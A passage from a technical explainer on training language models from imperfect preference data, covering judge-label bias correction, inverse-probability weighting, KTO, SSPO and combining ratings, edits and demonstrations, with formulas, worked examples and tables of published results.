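A DPO policy is a poor judge of unlabelled pairs, although the sign of the reward margin d shows which response it favours without a separate judge. Afzali and colleagues also trained small judges by fine-tuning followed by DPO and took the verdicts from the responses' probabilities. These judges were right on only 52% to 57% of pairs.

Labelling the policy's own training pairs this way, known as self-training, can also reinforce the policy's mistakes. If the policy wrongly gives the interval plan a margin of −0.2 against the slow plan, it labels the slow plan the winner, and training on that label makes the margin more negative. When the margin reaches −2, its confidence weight has risen from 0.10 to 0.76 without any new evidence. A confidence threshold can't catch this error, because training on the error raised the confidence. Using the policy's current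 probability σ(d) as a fractional label doesn't help either, because the loss is then already at its minimum and the gradient is zero.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, tried self-training on image generators, with human labels for a quarter of the pairs. Adding the self-labelled pairs to the labelled quarter changed PickScore, an automatic estimate of how much people would like an image, by between −0.01 and +0.03, on scores of about 22. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, apply pseudo-labels to single responses by comparing each response's reward with a threshold instead of with another response.

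### Correcting the judge with human labels

A separate judge avoids the feedback loop but still makes systematic errors. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that favours long answers. Collecting more labels from that judge only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. To measure the error, a developer needs human labels on some of the pairs the judge labelled.

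Let z be the human label: 1 if the first response wins, 0 if the second wins and ½ for a tie. The DPO loss can then be written as

log(1 + eᵈ) − z·d.

The loss equals −log σ(d) when z = 1, −log σ(−d) when z = 0, and the half-vote loss when z = ½. Only the second term contains the label, so a developer can compute the first term for every pair. Replacing an imputed label ẑ with the human label z changes the loss by −(z − ẑ)d.

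That suggests using imputed labels for all n pairs and estimating the average change from the m pairs that people have labelled:

L = (1/n) Σ_all [ log(1 + eᵈ) − ẑ·d ] − (1/m) Σ_labelled (z − ẑ)·d.

If the labelled pairs are a random sample, the second sum is correct on average for the whole file. The expected loss is then the same as if humans had labelled every pair, however inaccurate the judge is.

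Suppose there are 1,000 similar pairs. The judge picks the first response in 70% of them and people would pick it in 60%, but only a random 200 pairs have human labels. Training on the judge's labels alone gives a margin of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, when the correct margin is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Using the 200 human labels and the judge's labels for the other 800 gives the first response a share of 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.68 and a margin of 0.75, so most of the bias remains. In the labelled sample, the judge picks the first response 140 times and people pick it 120 times, so the average of z − ẑ (human label minus judge label) is −0.1. Adding this to the judge's share of 0.7 gives the correct share of 0.6 and margin of 0.41.

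This works only if the judge was not trained on the same 200 labels. A judge that has memorised them makes no errors on those pairs, so every correction is zero and the share stays at 0.68. Pham and colleagues consider using half the labels to train the judge and half for the correction, but warn that this weakens both when labels are scarce. They prefer a judge trained on other data. Another option is to train five judges, each on four fifths of the labelled pairs, and have each one label only the fifth it has not seen.

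The correction also changes what individual pairs do in training. Collecting terms shows that an unlabelled pair has the target ẑ, and a labelled one has the target

ẑ + (n/m)(z − ẑ).

If the judge picks the first response and a person picks the second, the target in this example is 1 + 5 × (0 − 1) = −4. The gradient of the loss with respect to d is then σ(d) + 4. At d = 0 this is 4.5, nine times the magnitude for an ordinary clear pair. The gradient always stays above 4, so the loss for this pair falls without limit as d becomes more negative. As with coin-flipped ties, a large model can keep lowering the loss by memorising individual pairs, so early stopping matters more than in plain DPO.

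### How good the judge has to be

Removing the bias adds noise, because each disagreement counts n/m times. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the judge. In the worked example, the variance of the corrected share is

[ V(z) + (1 − m/n) · ( V(ẑ) − 2·Cov(z, ẑ) ) ] / m,

where V is the variance of a label and Cov is the covariance between the human and imputed labels. With human labels alone it would be V(z)/m. The table converts the difference into an equivalent number of human labels. In all three rows, the judge favours the first response in 70% of pairs and people do so in 60%.

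| Judge and people disagree on | 200 human labels with full correction are worth | With the judge's weight tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of pairs | 400 labels | 412 labels |
| 20% of pairs | 240 labels | 273 labels |
| 40% of pairs | 133 labels | 203 labels |

With a judge that disagrees with people on 40% of pairs, the full correction does worse than throwing the judge away. The last column comes from a small change that protects against this:

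L = human loss on labelled pairs + λ · ( judge loss on all pairs − judge loss on labelled pairs ).

Each loss is an average. Setting λ = 1 gives the full correction, and λ = 0 gives plain DPO on the human labels. In this example the best λ is Cov(z, ẑ)/V(ẑ), which is 0.86, 0.62 and 0.14 for the three rows. A developer can estimate this value from the labelled sample. The same calculation shows why unlabelled pairs help less when there are few of them. Even with a perfect judge, the labelled set would be only as informative as human labels on every pair in the file.

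### Tests on images and text

Pham and colleagues tested the full correction on two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL. Each training set had 5,000 pairs. Humans labelled 1,250 of them, and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B imputed labels for the rest. The cross-entropy formula in their paper has a plus sign before the second term, which should be a minus. The figures are PickScores.

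| Training set and model | DPO, 25% human labels only | DPO, human and judge labels mixed | DeDPO | DPO, all human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiFA, SD 1.5 | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| FiFA, SDXL | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
| HPDv2, SD 1.5 | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.66 | 21.61 |
| HPDv2, SDXL | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |

DeDPO beats training on the labelled quarter alone in all four rows. On FiFA it roughly matches training on a full set of human labels. On HPDv2 there was almost no room to improve, because even a full set of human labels barely beat a quarter of them. The standard deviation of the scores is about 0.01 across test runs with 15 random seeds, so the FiFA gains are probably not due to chance in which images the models generated.

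The benefit was clearest when Pham and colleagues kept the number of human labels at about 1,200 and added more judge-labelled pairs. Ordinary DPO's score fell from 21.82 with 8,000 judge-labelled pairs to 21.69 with 98,000, while DeDPO's stayed between 21.89 and 21.96 throughout. These results fit Frauen and colleagues' argument that extra verdicts from a biased judge only reinforce that bias in the model.

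Pham and colleagues also tried labelling pairs with CLIP, an older image-text model that agreed with people on only about half the pairs, which is no better than chance. Qwen agreed with them on about 80%. On FiFA with SD 1.5, DeDPO still scored 21.90 with CLIP's labels, above full human labelling, which doesn't fit the theory. Labels at chance add no information about people's preferences, so the gain must have another source. One candidate is the factor n/m, which was 4 here and gives the human-labelled pairs more weight, much like a higher learning rate. In the other three settings, CLIP with the correction did about as well as the human labels alone, or slightly worse.

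Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran the main test on language models in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, using nearly the same loss, which they call DDPO. They started with fully labelled datasets, flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate a bad judge, and restored the true labels for a random 20% of the pairs. They also ran a more realistic test on dialogue, with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge and a 30-billion-parameter one standing in for people. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs.

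| Task | DPO, true and judge labels mixed | DDPO | DPO, all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, flipped labels | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries, flipped labels | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, flipped labels | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small Qwen judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

These are win rates at the lowest sampling temperature tested, against the model before DPO for the reviews and against the datasets' reference answers for the other tasks. The correction closes most of the gap to full labelling when the labels are flipped, and about 60% of it when the real judge is used.

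But the experiments did not include a model trained only on the 20% of pairs with true labels. By the variance formula, randomly flipping 40% of the judge's labels would make 200 corrected labels worth only about 130 plain ones, so ignoring the judge might have worked as well or better. Xia and colleagues prove that a related method, DIPO, is more precise than human labels alone, but the proof assumes that the judge's error shrinks to zero as the data grow. Random flips are also a special kind of error because they mostly shrink the margins. A lower β could partly offset this, but the experiments used default settings throughout.

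DIPO generates new answers during training and applies the correction to the estimated probability that people prefer the new policy's answers to the reference policy's. DIPO+, a version that gives the human labels extra weight, did better than DIPO in all seven comparisons. This result agrees with the advice to set λ below 1 for a weak judge.

### When some pairs were more likely to get labels

So far the labelled pairs have been a random sample of all the pairs. They are no longer one when the developer from the earlier example labels every coding pair but only a random tenth of the chat pairs. This time there are 200 coding pairs and 800 chat pairs, and people prefer the longer response in 80% of the coding pairs and 40% of the chat pairs. That makes 48% of all the pairs, but 69% of the 280 labelled ones.

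The tenfold weight on chat pairs corrects this, so the longer response wins (160 + 10 × 32)/1,000 = 48% of the weighted comparisons. This is inverse-probability weighting, which weights each label by 1/ρ(X), where ρ(X) is the chance that a pair with recorded features X gets a label. A large model might learn separate rules for code and chat from the unweighted labels, but the weights matter wherever it applies one rule to both.

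The same weights fit into the judge correction. In code, the loss for one pair is:

```
target = zhat                           # judge's label, from 0 to 1
if labelled:
    target = zhat + (z - zhat) / rho    # rho: this pair's chance of a label
loss = softplus(d) - target * d         # softplus(d) = log(1 + e^d)
```

If the labels are a random sample, rho is m/n and the code gives the earlier loss.

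Often the developer has to estimate ρ. Let g be the true share of people who prefer the first response in a group of pairs with the same features, ĝ the judge's average label there and ρ̂ the estimated chance of a label. On average, the target then differs from g by

(ĝ − g) · (1 − ρ/ρ̂).

The error is the judge's error multiplied by the relative error in the labelling chance, so it disappears if either the judge or the labelling chance is right. Statisticians call this double robustness. If the judge is off by 0.1 and the developer believes that 10% of pairs get labels when 8% do, the remaining error is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. With g = 0.6, the error would have been 0.1 using the judge alone and 0.12 using inverse-probability weighting alone.

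The method offers no protection if both parts are badly wrong, or if the labels are missing not at random. It also needs every pair to have had some chance of a label, because no weight can make up for a group that nobody sampled. A very small chance is nearly as bad, because at ρ = 0.01 each label counts 100 times and a few careless raters can dominate the correction. Capping the weights reduces this noise but brings back some bias. The simplest safeguard is for the developer to randomly select which pairs to label and record the selection probabilities, so that ρ is known exactly.

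The human-labelled pairs may also come from a different model than the unlabelled ones. To correct for this, Xia and colleagues weight each labelled pair by how likely the new model, which produced the unlabelled pairs, is to produce its two responses, divided by how likely the old model was. These weights can become very large for long responses. If the new model gives each token just 1% more probability than the old one, and both responses are 200 tokens long, the pair's weight is 1.01⁴⁰⁰, or about 54. Their tests of DDPO drew both sets of pairs from the same source, so they don't show how well the weights work.

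### Bounds when the missing verdicts may be different

Suppose raters chose which pairs to skip, and only 40% of the pairs ended up with labels. Of those, 75% favour A, which could be the longer response or the one from the newer model. If the labels were missing at random, 75% would be a reasonable estimate for all pairs. Otherwise, we know only that 0.4 × 0.75 = 30% of all pairs favour A and 10% favour B. The unlabelled 60% could all favour B or all favour A, so A's true share lies between 30% and 90%.

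That puts the margin anywhere from −0.85 to 2.20, so the developer can't tell which response people prefer overall. The range is the same if ties count as half-votes, because every vote still lies between 0 and 1. Imputed labels narrow the range only if the developer has a reason to trust the judge on the pairs that raters skipped.

An assumption about the skipped pairs can narrow the range. If they were all ties, A's share would be 30% + 60% × 0.5 = 60%. If the odds in favour of A among the skipped pairs were between half and twice the odds among the labelled ones, the share would lie between 66% and 81%. Statisticians call this kind of calculation a sensitivity analysis, and Frauen and colleagues list it among the tools researchers could apply to preference data.

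New labels narrow the range without such an assumption. Suppose raters skipped 600 of 1,000 pairs, and the developer sends a random 50 of those to raters who must answer. If 30 of the 50 favour A, the estimated share favouring A in the whole file is 30% + 60% × 0.6 = 66%. The 95% interval is about 58% to 74%, which is 16 points wide, compared with the original 60-point range. This works only if the sample is random and the new raters don't skip the same hard cases.

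### Which pairs to send to people next

A random sample is good for measuring the judge's errors, but other choices can teach the model more per label. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, review the statistical theory. In the standard setting, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the Fisher information from comparing two responses is

σ(d) · σ(−d) · Δφ Δφᵀ,

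where Δφ is the vector of differences between their features. The first two factors peak at 0.25 when d = 0 and fall to 0.018 at d = 4, where everyone already knows the answer. But a small margin is not enough. The two clarifying questions about running have a margin near zero and almost identical features, so another verdict on them teaches the model little. The two training plans also have an uncertain verdict but differ in a way that matters for many other prompts. If their features differ by ten times as much, the comparison provides a hundred times the information.

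The survey describes a rule called D-optimal design, which discourages repetition by picking the batch of pairs that maximises the determinant of the summed information matrix. If the file already contains 10 units of information about one feature and 1 unit about another, adding 0.25 units to the first raises the determinant by 2.5%, while adding them to the second raises it by 25%.

Other rules pick the pairs about which the model is most uncertain, which can waste the labelling budget on ties. A preference probability near 0.5 may mean that the responses are equally good or that the model hasn't learned to compare them, and a label helps much only in the second case. Training several judges on different samples of the labels helps to separate the two cases. If all of them give a probability near 0.5, the pair is more likely to be a tie. If their probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.9, a human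 label is worth paying for.

The choice of rater also matters. In the models the survey covers, each rater's reliability multiplies the reward difference, so doubling the reliability yields four times as much information on a very close pair. Some methods therefore choose the pair and the rater together. It is still unclear how good the theory's approximations are for large neural networks. The survey reports no experiments comparing these rules for DPO.

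Labels used to correct a judge should go more often to pairs where the judge is often wrong. For a fixed labelling budget, the correction is least noisy when each pair's chance of being labelled is proportional to the square root of the judge's average squared error on pairs of that kind. If the judge disagrees with people on 40% of chat pairs and 10% of coding pairs, the best labelling rate for chat pairs is twice the rate for coding pairs.

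A developer with a budget of 50 labels for the audit's 150 unfunded pairs could combine these aims. If several judges disagree about 50 of the pairs, the developer could give each of those a 60% chance of being labelled and each of the other 100 a 20% chance, for an average of 50 labels. Every pair then has a known chance of selection, so the developer can also use the new labels to correct the judge on the pairs still unlabelled.

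## Training on responses that have no partner

In the audit, 160 of the 1,000 records are log entries with a single response. Suppose users gave 90 of these a thumbs-up and 10 a thumbs-down, and left 60 unrated. Because there is no second response whose reward can be subtracted, the β · log Z(x) term in the reward does not cancel.

That term differs between prompts. Suppose β = 1 and two prompts each have two possible answers that the reference policy gives equally often. The answers to the easier prompt have rewards of 3 and 1, and the answers to the harder one have rewards of 1 and −1. Under the optimal policy, an answer with reward 1 has an implicit reward of −1.43 on the easier prompt and 0.57 on the harder one. The implicit reward only shows how an answer compares with other answers to the same prompt, so a method that learns from a thumbs-up needs a substitute for the missing partner.

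### KTO: a reference point in place of a partner

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) compares each response with a reference point. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took the idea from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge outcomes as gains or losses and feel losses more strongly. If r is the response's implicit reward, the loss is

approved: λ_D · [ 1 − σ(r − z₀) ]

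rejected: λ_U · [ 1 − σ(z₀ − r) ].

The reference point z₀ is β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). The weights λ_D and λ_U apply to approved ("desirable") and rejected ("undesirable") responses, respectively. KTO minimises the average of this loss over all rated responses.

The KL divergence is a sensible reference point because β times it equals the average implicit reward of the policy's own answers. Under the optimal policy, subtracting this average from a response's implicit reward for the same prompt cancels β · log Z(x) exactly, leaving the response's reward minus the average reward of the policy's answers to that prompt. In the example, the answer with reward 1 is 1.76 below average on the easier prompt and 0.24 above average on the harder one.

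Computing this exactly would mean generating many answers to every prompt. KTO instead matches each prompt in a small batch with another prompt's response and averages the log-probability ratios:

```
r  = beta * (logp(y, x) - logp_ref(y, x))
z0 = beta * max(0, mean(logp(y_other, x) - logp_ref(y_other, x)))
z0 = stop_gradient(z0)              # one value for the whole batch

if approved: loss = lam_D * (1 - sigmoid(r - z0))
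if rejected: loss = lam_U * (1 - sigmoid(z0 - r))
```

This estimate is cheap but biased, and all prompts in the batch share it, so the prompt-specific term cancels only roughly.

Suppose one user approved the four-week running plan and another rejected the useless remark. With β = 0.1, their implicit rewards were 0.6 and −0.4. If the estimated KL divergence is 2, then z₀ = 0.2. With both weights at 1, the losses are

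approved plan: 1 − σ(0.6 − 0.2) = 1 − 0.599 = 0.401

rejected remark: 1 − σ(0.2 + 0.4) = 1 − 0.646 = 0.354.

A gradient descent step raises the plan's probability with weight σ(0.4) · σ(−0.4) = 0.24 and lowers the remark's with weight 0.23. This weight is never above 0.25, and it shrinks as a response moves further above or below the reference point. An approved response 4 below the reference point gets a weight of only 0.018, whereas DPO gives a clear pair with a margin of −4 a weight of 0.98. Ratings that strongly contradict the policy therefore have little effect in KTO, which helps when a user clicked the wrong button but hurts when the rating is correct. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more passes through the data to reduce this underfitting.

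### Nine approvals for every rejection

With equal weights, the 90 approvals start with nine times the total pull of the 10 rejections. Ethayarajh and colleagues found by experiment that it usually works best to keep

λ_D · n_D / (λ_U · n_U) between 1 and 1.5,

where n_D and n_U are the numbers of approved and rejected responses. With λ_D = 1, the ratio is 9/λ_U, so λ_U should be between 6 and 9. At λ_U = 8, the loss on the rejected remark rises from 0.354 to 2.83. For tasks where avoiding bad output matters most, such as preventing toxic text, they suggest a ratio below 1, which here means λ_U above 9.

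The weights also decide which responses KTO encourages. Suppose users approve a share q of the responses of some kind. The pushes up and down balance when λ_D · q = λ_U · (1 − q), so KTO raises the probability of these responses only if

q > λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U).

With equal weights, the cutoff is 50%. It rises to 86% at λ_U = 6 and to 90%, the average approval rate in the file, at λ_U = 9. A style of answer that 80% of users approve therefore becomes more likely under equal weights but less likely under the recommended ones. This makes sense if 80% is a poor result for the product, but not if that style is mostly used for harder questions.

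Unlike DPO, KTO has no finite target when verdicts are mixed. If a share q of comparisons favors one response, DPO settles at a margin of log(q/(1 − q)). KTO keeps moving a response's reward in the direction of whichever verdict outweighs the other, though by smaller and smaller amounts. Approval rates of 91% and 99% therefore both raise the reward without a finite limit, but at different speeds.

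A weight of 8 also makes each rejection count as much as eight approvals. The file has only ten rejections, so the developer can read them all in a few minutes and remove any that were clearly made by mistake.

### KTO and DPO since 2024

In the original experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. The researchers got most of the data by splitting clear pairs, counting each winner as approved and each loser as rejected. In one test they kept only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained this way beat the reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO with full pairs. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly four points, so the test shows that KTO can work without paired responses, but not that it works better than DPO.

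Newer comparisons have no consistent winner. Lee, Lim and colleagues, whose own method for unrated responses is discussed below, trained Mistral- and Llama-based models on small samples of general, medical and business preferences. KTO scored higher than DPO in 9 of 12 comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo judges answers, but the gaps varied a lot. On the larger medical sample, KTO's length-corrected win rate for the Llama-based model was 14.2%, compared with 7.8% for DPO. On the smaller medical sample, DPO scored higher with the Mistral-based model, 8.7% to 6.4%.

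In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained models on preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. The table shows how often GPT-5-nano chose Llama-3.1-8B's news summaries over human-written ones.

| Supervised fine-tuning data | Preference data | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
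| none | Reddit | 58.1% | 41.0% |
| Reddit | Reddit | 38.3% | 51.1% |
| Reddit and news | Reddit | 68.5% | 55.4% |
| news | Reddit | 56.8% | 56.4% |
| synthetic news | synthetic news | 78.5% | 83.0% |

The choice of training data changes the result by up to 42 points and changes which method scores higher. In the last row, a larger model wrote the preferred summaries, and the rejected ones were the original references. Supervised fine-tuning on the larger model's summaries alone reached 83.4%, and neither preference method improved on this. The synthetic data also made the models' outputs much less varied.

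All these KTO runs used preference pairs split into separate examples, so approvals and rejections were equally common and covered the same prompts. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users have neither property, so the results are weak evidence of how KTO handles feedback logged from a product.

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a learning rate for KTO that is 2 to 10 times DPO's. A developer who compares the two methods by changing the loss but keeping DPO's learning rate may therefore underestimate KTO.

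### Responses with no rating at all

KTO can't use the 60 unrated responses. Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization (SSPO), the method by Lee and colleagues, labels them. It learns from clear pairs how winners and losers tend to score, sets a threshold between the two groups, and treats unrated responses that score above the threshold as winners and those below as losers.

The score, which comes from SimPO, is β times the response's average log-probability per token. In each batch, SSPO smooths the scores of the winners and losers into two curves, p_w and p_l, and picks the threshold δ that minimises the estimated error rate

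P(win) · [ share of p_w below δ ] + P(lose) · [ share of p_l above δ ].

A running average keeps the threshold from jumping between batches. P(win) is the developer's guess at the share of winners among the unrated responses, and 0.5 worked best in the experiments. Each unrated response adds a loss of −log σ(score − δ) if it is a pseudo-winner, or −log σ(δ − score) if it is a pseudo-loser.

Since early scores are unreliable, training starts with the clear pairs. The total loss at step τ is

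γ · (loss on clear pairs) + (1 − γ) · (loss on pseudo-labelled responses),

with γ = max( γ_min, e^(−λτ) ).

The minimum γ_min is the fraction of the data that is clear pairs, which is 0.029 for 611 pairs and 20,786 single responses. With a decay rate λ of 0.005, γ falls to 0.61 after 100 steps and 0.08 after 500, and reaches the minimum after about 710 steps.

### What the threshold theorem guarantees

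Lee and colleagues prove that a good threshold exists under certain conditions. Suppose the n winners' scores are independent draws from one distribution with mean μ_w, and the n losers' scores are independent draws from another with a lower mean μ_l. Both distributions must be sub-Gaussian, which means their tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's with spreads s_w and s_l. If t₁ and t₂ satisfy

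n · [ exp(−t₁²/(2s_l²)) + exp(−t₂²/(2s_w²)) ] ≤ α,

and μ_l + t₁ = μ_w − t₂, then a threshold at that point has every loser below it and every winner above it with probability at least 1 − α.

The theorem's conditions are very hard to meet. For n = 611, α = 0.05 and equal spreads, the two means must be about nine standard deviations apart. If the scores are normal and independent, a model that ranks 75% of pairs correctly separates the means by only about one standard deviation, and the best threshold mislabels 32% of single responses. The theorem also covers only the clear pairs, and the unrated responses may come from other prompts with higher or lower typical scores.

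SSPO's loss makes mislabelling near the threshold worse. It pushes a response 0.1 above the threshold up with weight 0.475 and pushes one 0.1 below it down equally hard, although their scores are almost the same. A response 3 above the threshold has a weight of 0.047. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that the push weakens with distance from the threshold, although they describe it as strongest far away. Confidence weighting, which Afzali and colleagues used for imputed labels, gives borderline cases almost no weight. The scores also come from the policy in training, so SSPO has the same feedback loop as other self-training methods.

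### Where SSPO's gains come from

The main experiments used 1% (611) or 10% (6,113) of UltraFeedback's pairs, plus the 20,786 single responses from the dialogue dataset UltraChat. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. DPO with imitation also trained the model to reproduce every UltraChat response through supervised fine-tuning.

| Method | Mistral-7B, 1% | Mistral-7B, 10% | Llama 3-8B, 1% | Llama 3-8B, 10% |
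|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.0% | 18.0% | 12.1% | 13.0% |
| KTO | 16.4% | 18.8% | 14.4% | 16.7% |
| SSPO | 26.7% | 30.0% | 14.8% | 20.7% |
| DPO with imitation | 26.5% | 29.5% | not reported | not reported |

Lee and colleagues emphasise that Mistral trained with SSPO on 1% of the pairs beat every standard baseline trained on 10%. All the models started from versions already fine-tuned on UltraChat, but the DPO and KTO training did not use the UltraChat responses. When DPO training also includes imitating those responses, SSPO's lead over DPO falls from 9.7 points to 0.2 with 1% of the pairs, and from 12.0 to 0.5 with 10%. Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from further training on this text, and little comes from sorting it into winners and losers. The schedule also has a small effect, since a constant γ of 0.5 scored 29.3% with 10% of the pairs.

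Imitation suits UltraChat because its responses are meant as good examples. A product log also contains bad answers, which would be harmful to imitate. A threshold could be more useful there, but these experiments don't test that.

The results of a small synthetic experiment are harder to believe. GPT-2 was trained to prefer the shortest of ten words to the longest, using a few labelled pairs and 1,000 unlabelled examples. With ten correctly labelled pairs, SSPO reached 84.1% accuracy and DPO 74.3%. With half of the ten labels reversed, SSPO still reached 75.7%, although labels that are wrong half the time carry no information about which word is better. With 100 pairs and half the labels reversed, its accuracy fell to 56.3%. The 75.7% result may be due to chance, or the validation data used to choose the model may have supplied the missing information.

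SSPO is hardly worth the effort for the 60 unrated responses in the audit. A developer with thousands of unrated responses could pick out the good ones, fine-tune a model on them, and use that model as the baseline SSPO has to beat.

### Building pairs from separate scores

If several responses to the same prompt have scores, the developer can pair them and use DPO, with the higher-scoring response as the winner. Coarse scores produce many ties. If each answer independently has a 90% chance of approval, two answers get the same rating 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Most of these ties are two approvals, which show that both answers were acceptable but not that they were equally good. Training these pairs towards d = 0 would treat a missing comparison as a tie.

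In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) sampled eight programs per problem and ran each one against the problem's tests. DPO can learn from a problem only if one program passes and another fails. Eight independent attempts include both outcomes with probability 57% for a problem the model solves 90% of the time, and 34% for one it solves 5% of the time. KTO doesn't need pairs, so it can also use a problem where all eight programs pass or all fail.

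The audit's 100 rated responses answer different prompts, so they can't form DPO pairs, which need two responses to the same prompt. If a developer paired an approved running plan with a rejected answer about taxes, the ratings might differ because users are harder to please on tax questions, and the margin between the two responses would be off by β times the difference between the prompts' log Z(x). The developer can generate a second response to the same prompt, but the new pair still needs a label, even if the logged response got a thumbs-down, because the new response could be worse.

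KTO can use scores on a finer scale directly. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest setting a cutoff and giving more weight to scores farther from it. On a five-point scale with a cutoff of 3, for example, a score of 5 could count as an approval with weight 2 and a score of 4 as an approval with weight 1, while a score of 3 would be left out. Subtracting each rater's average score first would help if some raters are stricter than others.

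### When an approval says less than a comparison, and when it says more

An approval usually carries less information when most responses are acceptable. If 90% of ratings are approvals, a rating provides at most 0.47 bits of information on average, compared with one bit for a comparison in which either answer is equally likely to be preferred. A rating also depends on the difficulty of the prompt and the user's standards, as well as the quality of the answer. In a comparison, one person judges two answers to the same request, so most of the effect of difficulty and standards cancels out. Users who leave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings may also be unusually pleased or annoyed.

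An approve-or-reject label can be more informative than a comparison when the absolute level of quality matters. If two answers are both bad, a comparison still produces a winner and DPO trains the model towards it, whereas rejecting both trains the model away from both. Splitting clear pairs into single examples for KTO loses this advantage, because it assumes that every winner was good and every loser bad, an assumption that Ethayarajh and colleagues call naive.

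Ratings are particularly informative when they come from an objective test. Nechnech and colleagues divided programs into functions and tested each one, so that training could penalise the faulty function in a failing program and reinforce the correct ones. On BigCodeBench Hard, this gave relative gains of 11.5% and 11.3% over KTO with whole-program ratings for Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The smaller model started at 5.4%, so its absolute gain was probably under one percentage point. When a language model replaced the tests, it marked too many functions as failing, and training on its labels made the results worse.

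KTO can make good use of the 25 audit pairs that people marked "tie (bothbad)" because, unlike the tie models, it can count each pair as two rejections. Adding these to the log gives 90 approvals and 60 rejections, a ratio of 1.5, so λ_D = λ_U = 1 already falls within the recommended range. But the extra rejections come from a different interface, so the developer should check that the two sources cover similar prompts. Otherwise the model may learn to avoid features typical of one source instead of those that make an answer bad.

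## Combining comparisons with ratings, edits and demonstrations

Developers who count "both bad" pairs as rejections in a log of thumbs-up ratings are already mixing two kinds of feedback, and many have other kinds too. Users edit answers before using them, experts write example answers from scratch, and raters leave scores or written critiques. Suppose a judge compares the interval plan with the slow plan and calls it a tie, a rater scores them 4 and 3 out of 5, and a user who received the interval plan edits it. The tie suggests a margin of zero and the ratings suggest a positive one, while the edit doesn't involve the slow plan.

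*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) combines different kinds of feedback by treating each as evidence about the same reward.

### Every signal as a choice

In this account, which comes from robotics, a person who gives feedback picks one option from a set. The probability of picking option c is

P(c) = exp( b · r(c) ) / Σ exp( b · r(c′) ),

where the sum runs over all the options the person had, and r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that the option stands for. If an option stands for several possible behaviours, r(c) is their average reward. The number b is the person's reliability. At b = 0 they choose at random, and with a very large b they almost always choose the best option. (Jeon and colleagues write β for this number, which in DPO already means the price of leaving the reference policy.)

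People often give feedback without being shown the options they are choosing between. For example, someone who presses a robot's off button could have let it continue, so the press is evidence that stopping has a higher reward than whatever the robot was about to do. Jeon and colleagues warn that a guess about these unseen options can be wrong, which makes the inferred reward less accurate.

With two responses and b = 1, the formula gives the Bradley-Terry model. It can also include ties if "tie" stands for a coin flip between the two responses. The average reward of a tie is then (r₁ + r₂)/2, and the three verdicts have odds of λ₁ : λ₂ : √(λ₁λ₂), which is the Davidson model with ν = 1/2.

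### Four likelihoods and their sum

The likelihoods for the other common signals are

clear comparison: σ( b · (r₁ − r₂) )

rating of k: σ( b · (ψₖ − r) ) − σ( b · (ψₖ₋₁ − r) )

edit: σ( b · (r_edited − r_original) )

demonstration: exp( b · r(y) ) / Σ exp( b · r(y′) ), summed over every possible response y′.

The rating formula uses ordinal regression, as for graded comparisons, but applies it to one response's reward instead of a margin. The cutpoints ψ separate neighbouring scores. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula with b = 1. The edit formula treats an edit as a comparison in which the new version is preferred to the original. A thumbs-up can also be treated as a comparison, with the response chosen over what the person expected. That expectation resembles KTO's reference point.

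If the signals are independent once the reward is known, their likelihoods multiply, so a developer can add the log-likelihoods and fit one reward to all the feedback. Each kind of feedback has its own reliability, b. The developer can estimate only the ratios between these reliabilities from the data, because doubling every b and halving every reward and cutpoint leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

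The sum in the demonstration formula covers every possible text, so nobody can compute it. DPO's algebra removes it in one special case. Suppose the writer is more likely to consider responses that the reference policy also favours, so that each term has an extra factor π_ref(y|x). With b = 1/β, the likelihood is then

π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

which is the optimal policy's own probability of the response. The loss is −log π(y|x), the ordinary loss for supervised fine-tuning. Adding that loss to DPO is therefore a joint likelihood in which the writer has reliability 1/β and the judge has reliability 1.

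A developer who adds the two losses without a weight may not notice that, with β = 0.1, this treats the writer as ten times as reliable as the judge. At the start of training, a demonstration raises its response's log-probability with weight 1, whereas a clear pair changes the log-probability of each of its responses with weight 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so one demonstration has as much effect as 20 clear pairs.

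### One prompt, three signals

In this example, the interval plan has reward r₁, the slow plan r₂, and the edited interval plan r₃. Every reliability is 1, and the cutpoints are −3, −1, 1 and 3, so a score of 3 fits a reward near 0 and a score of 4 fits one near 2. Each reward has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The table gives the most probable rewards as we add the signals.

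| Evidence | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | Margin r₁ − r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tie | 0 | 0 | no edit yet | 0 |
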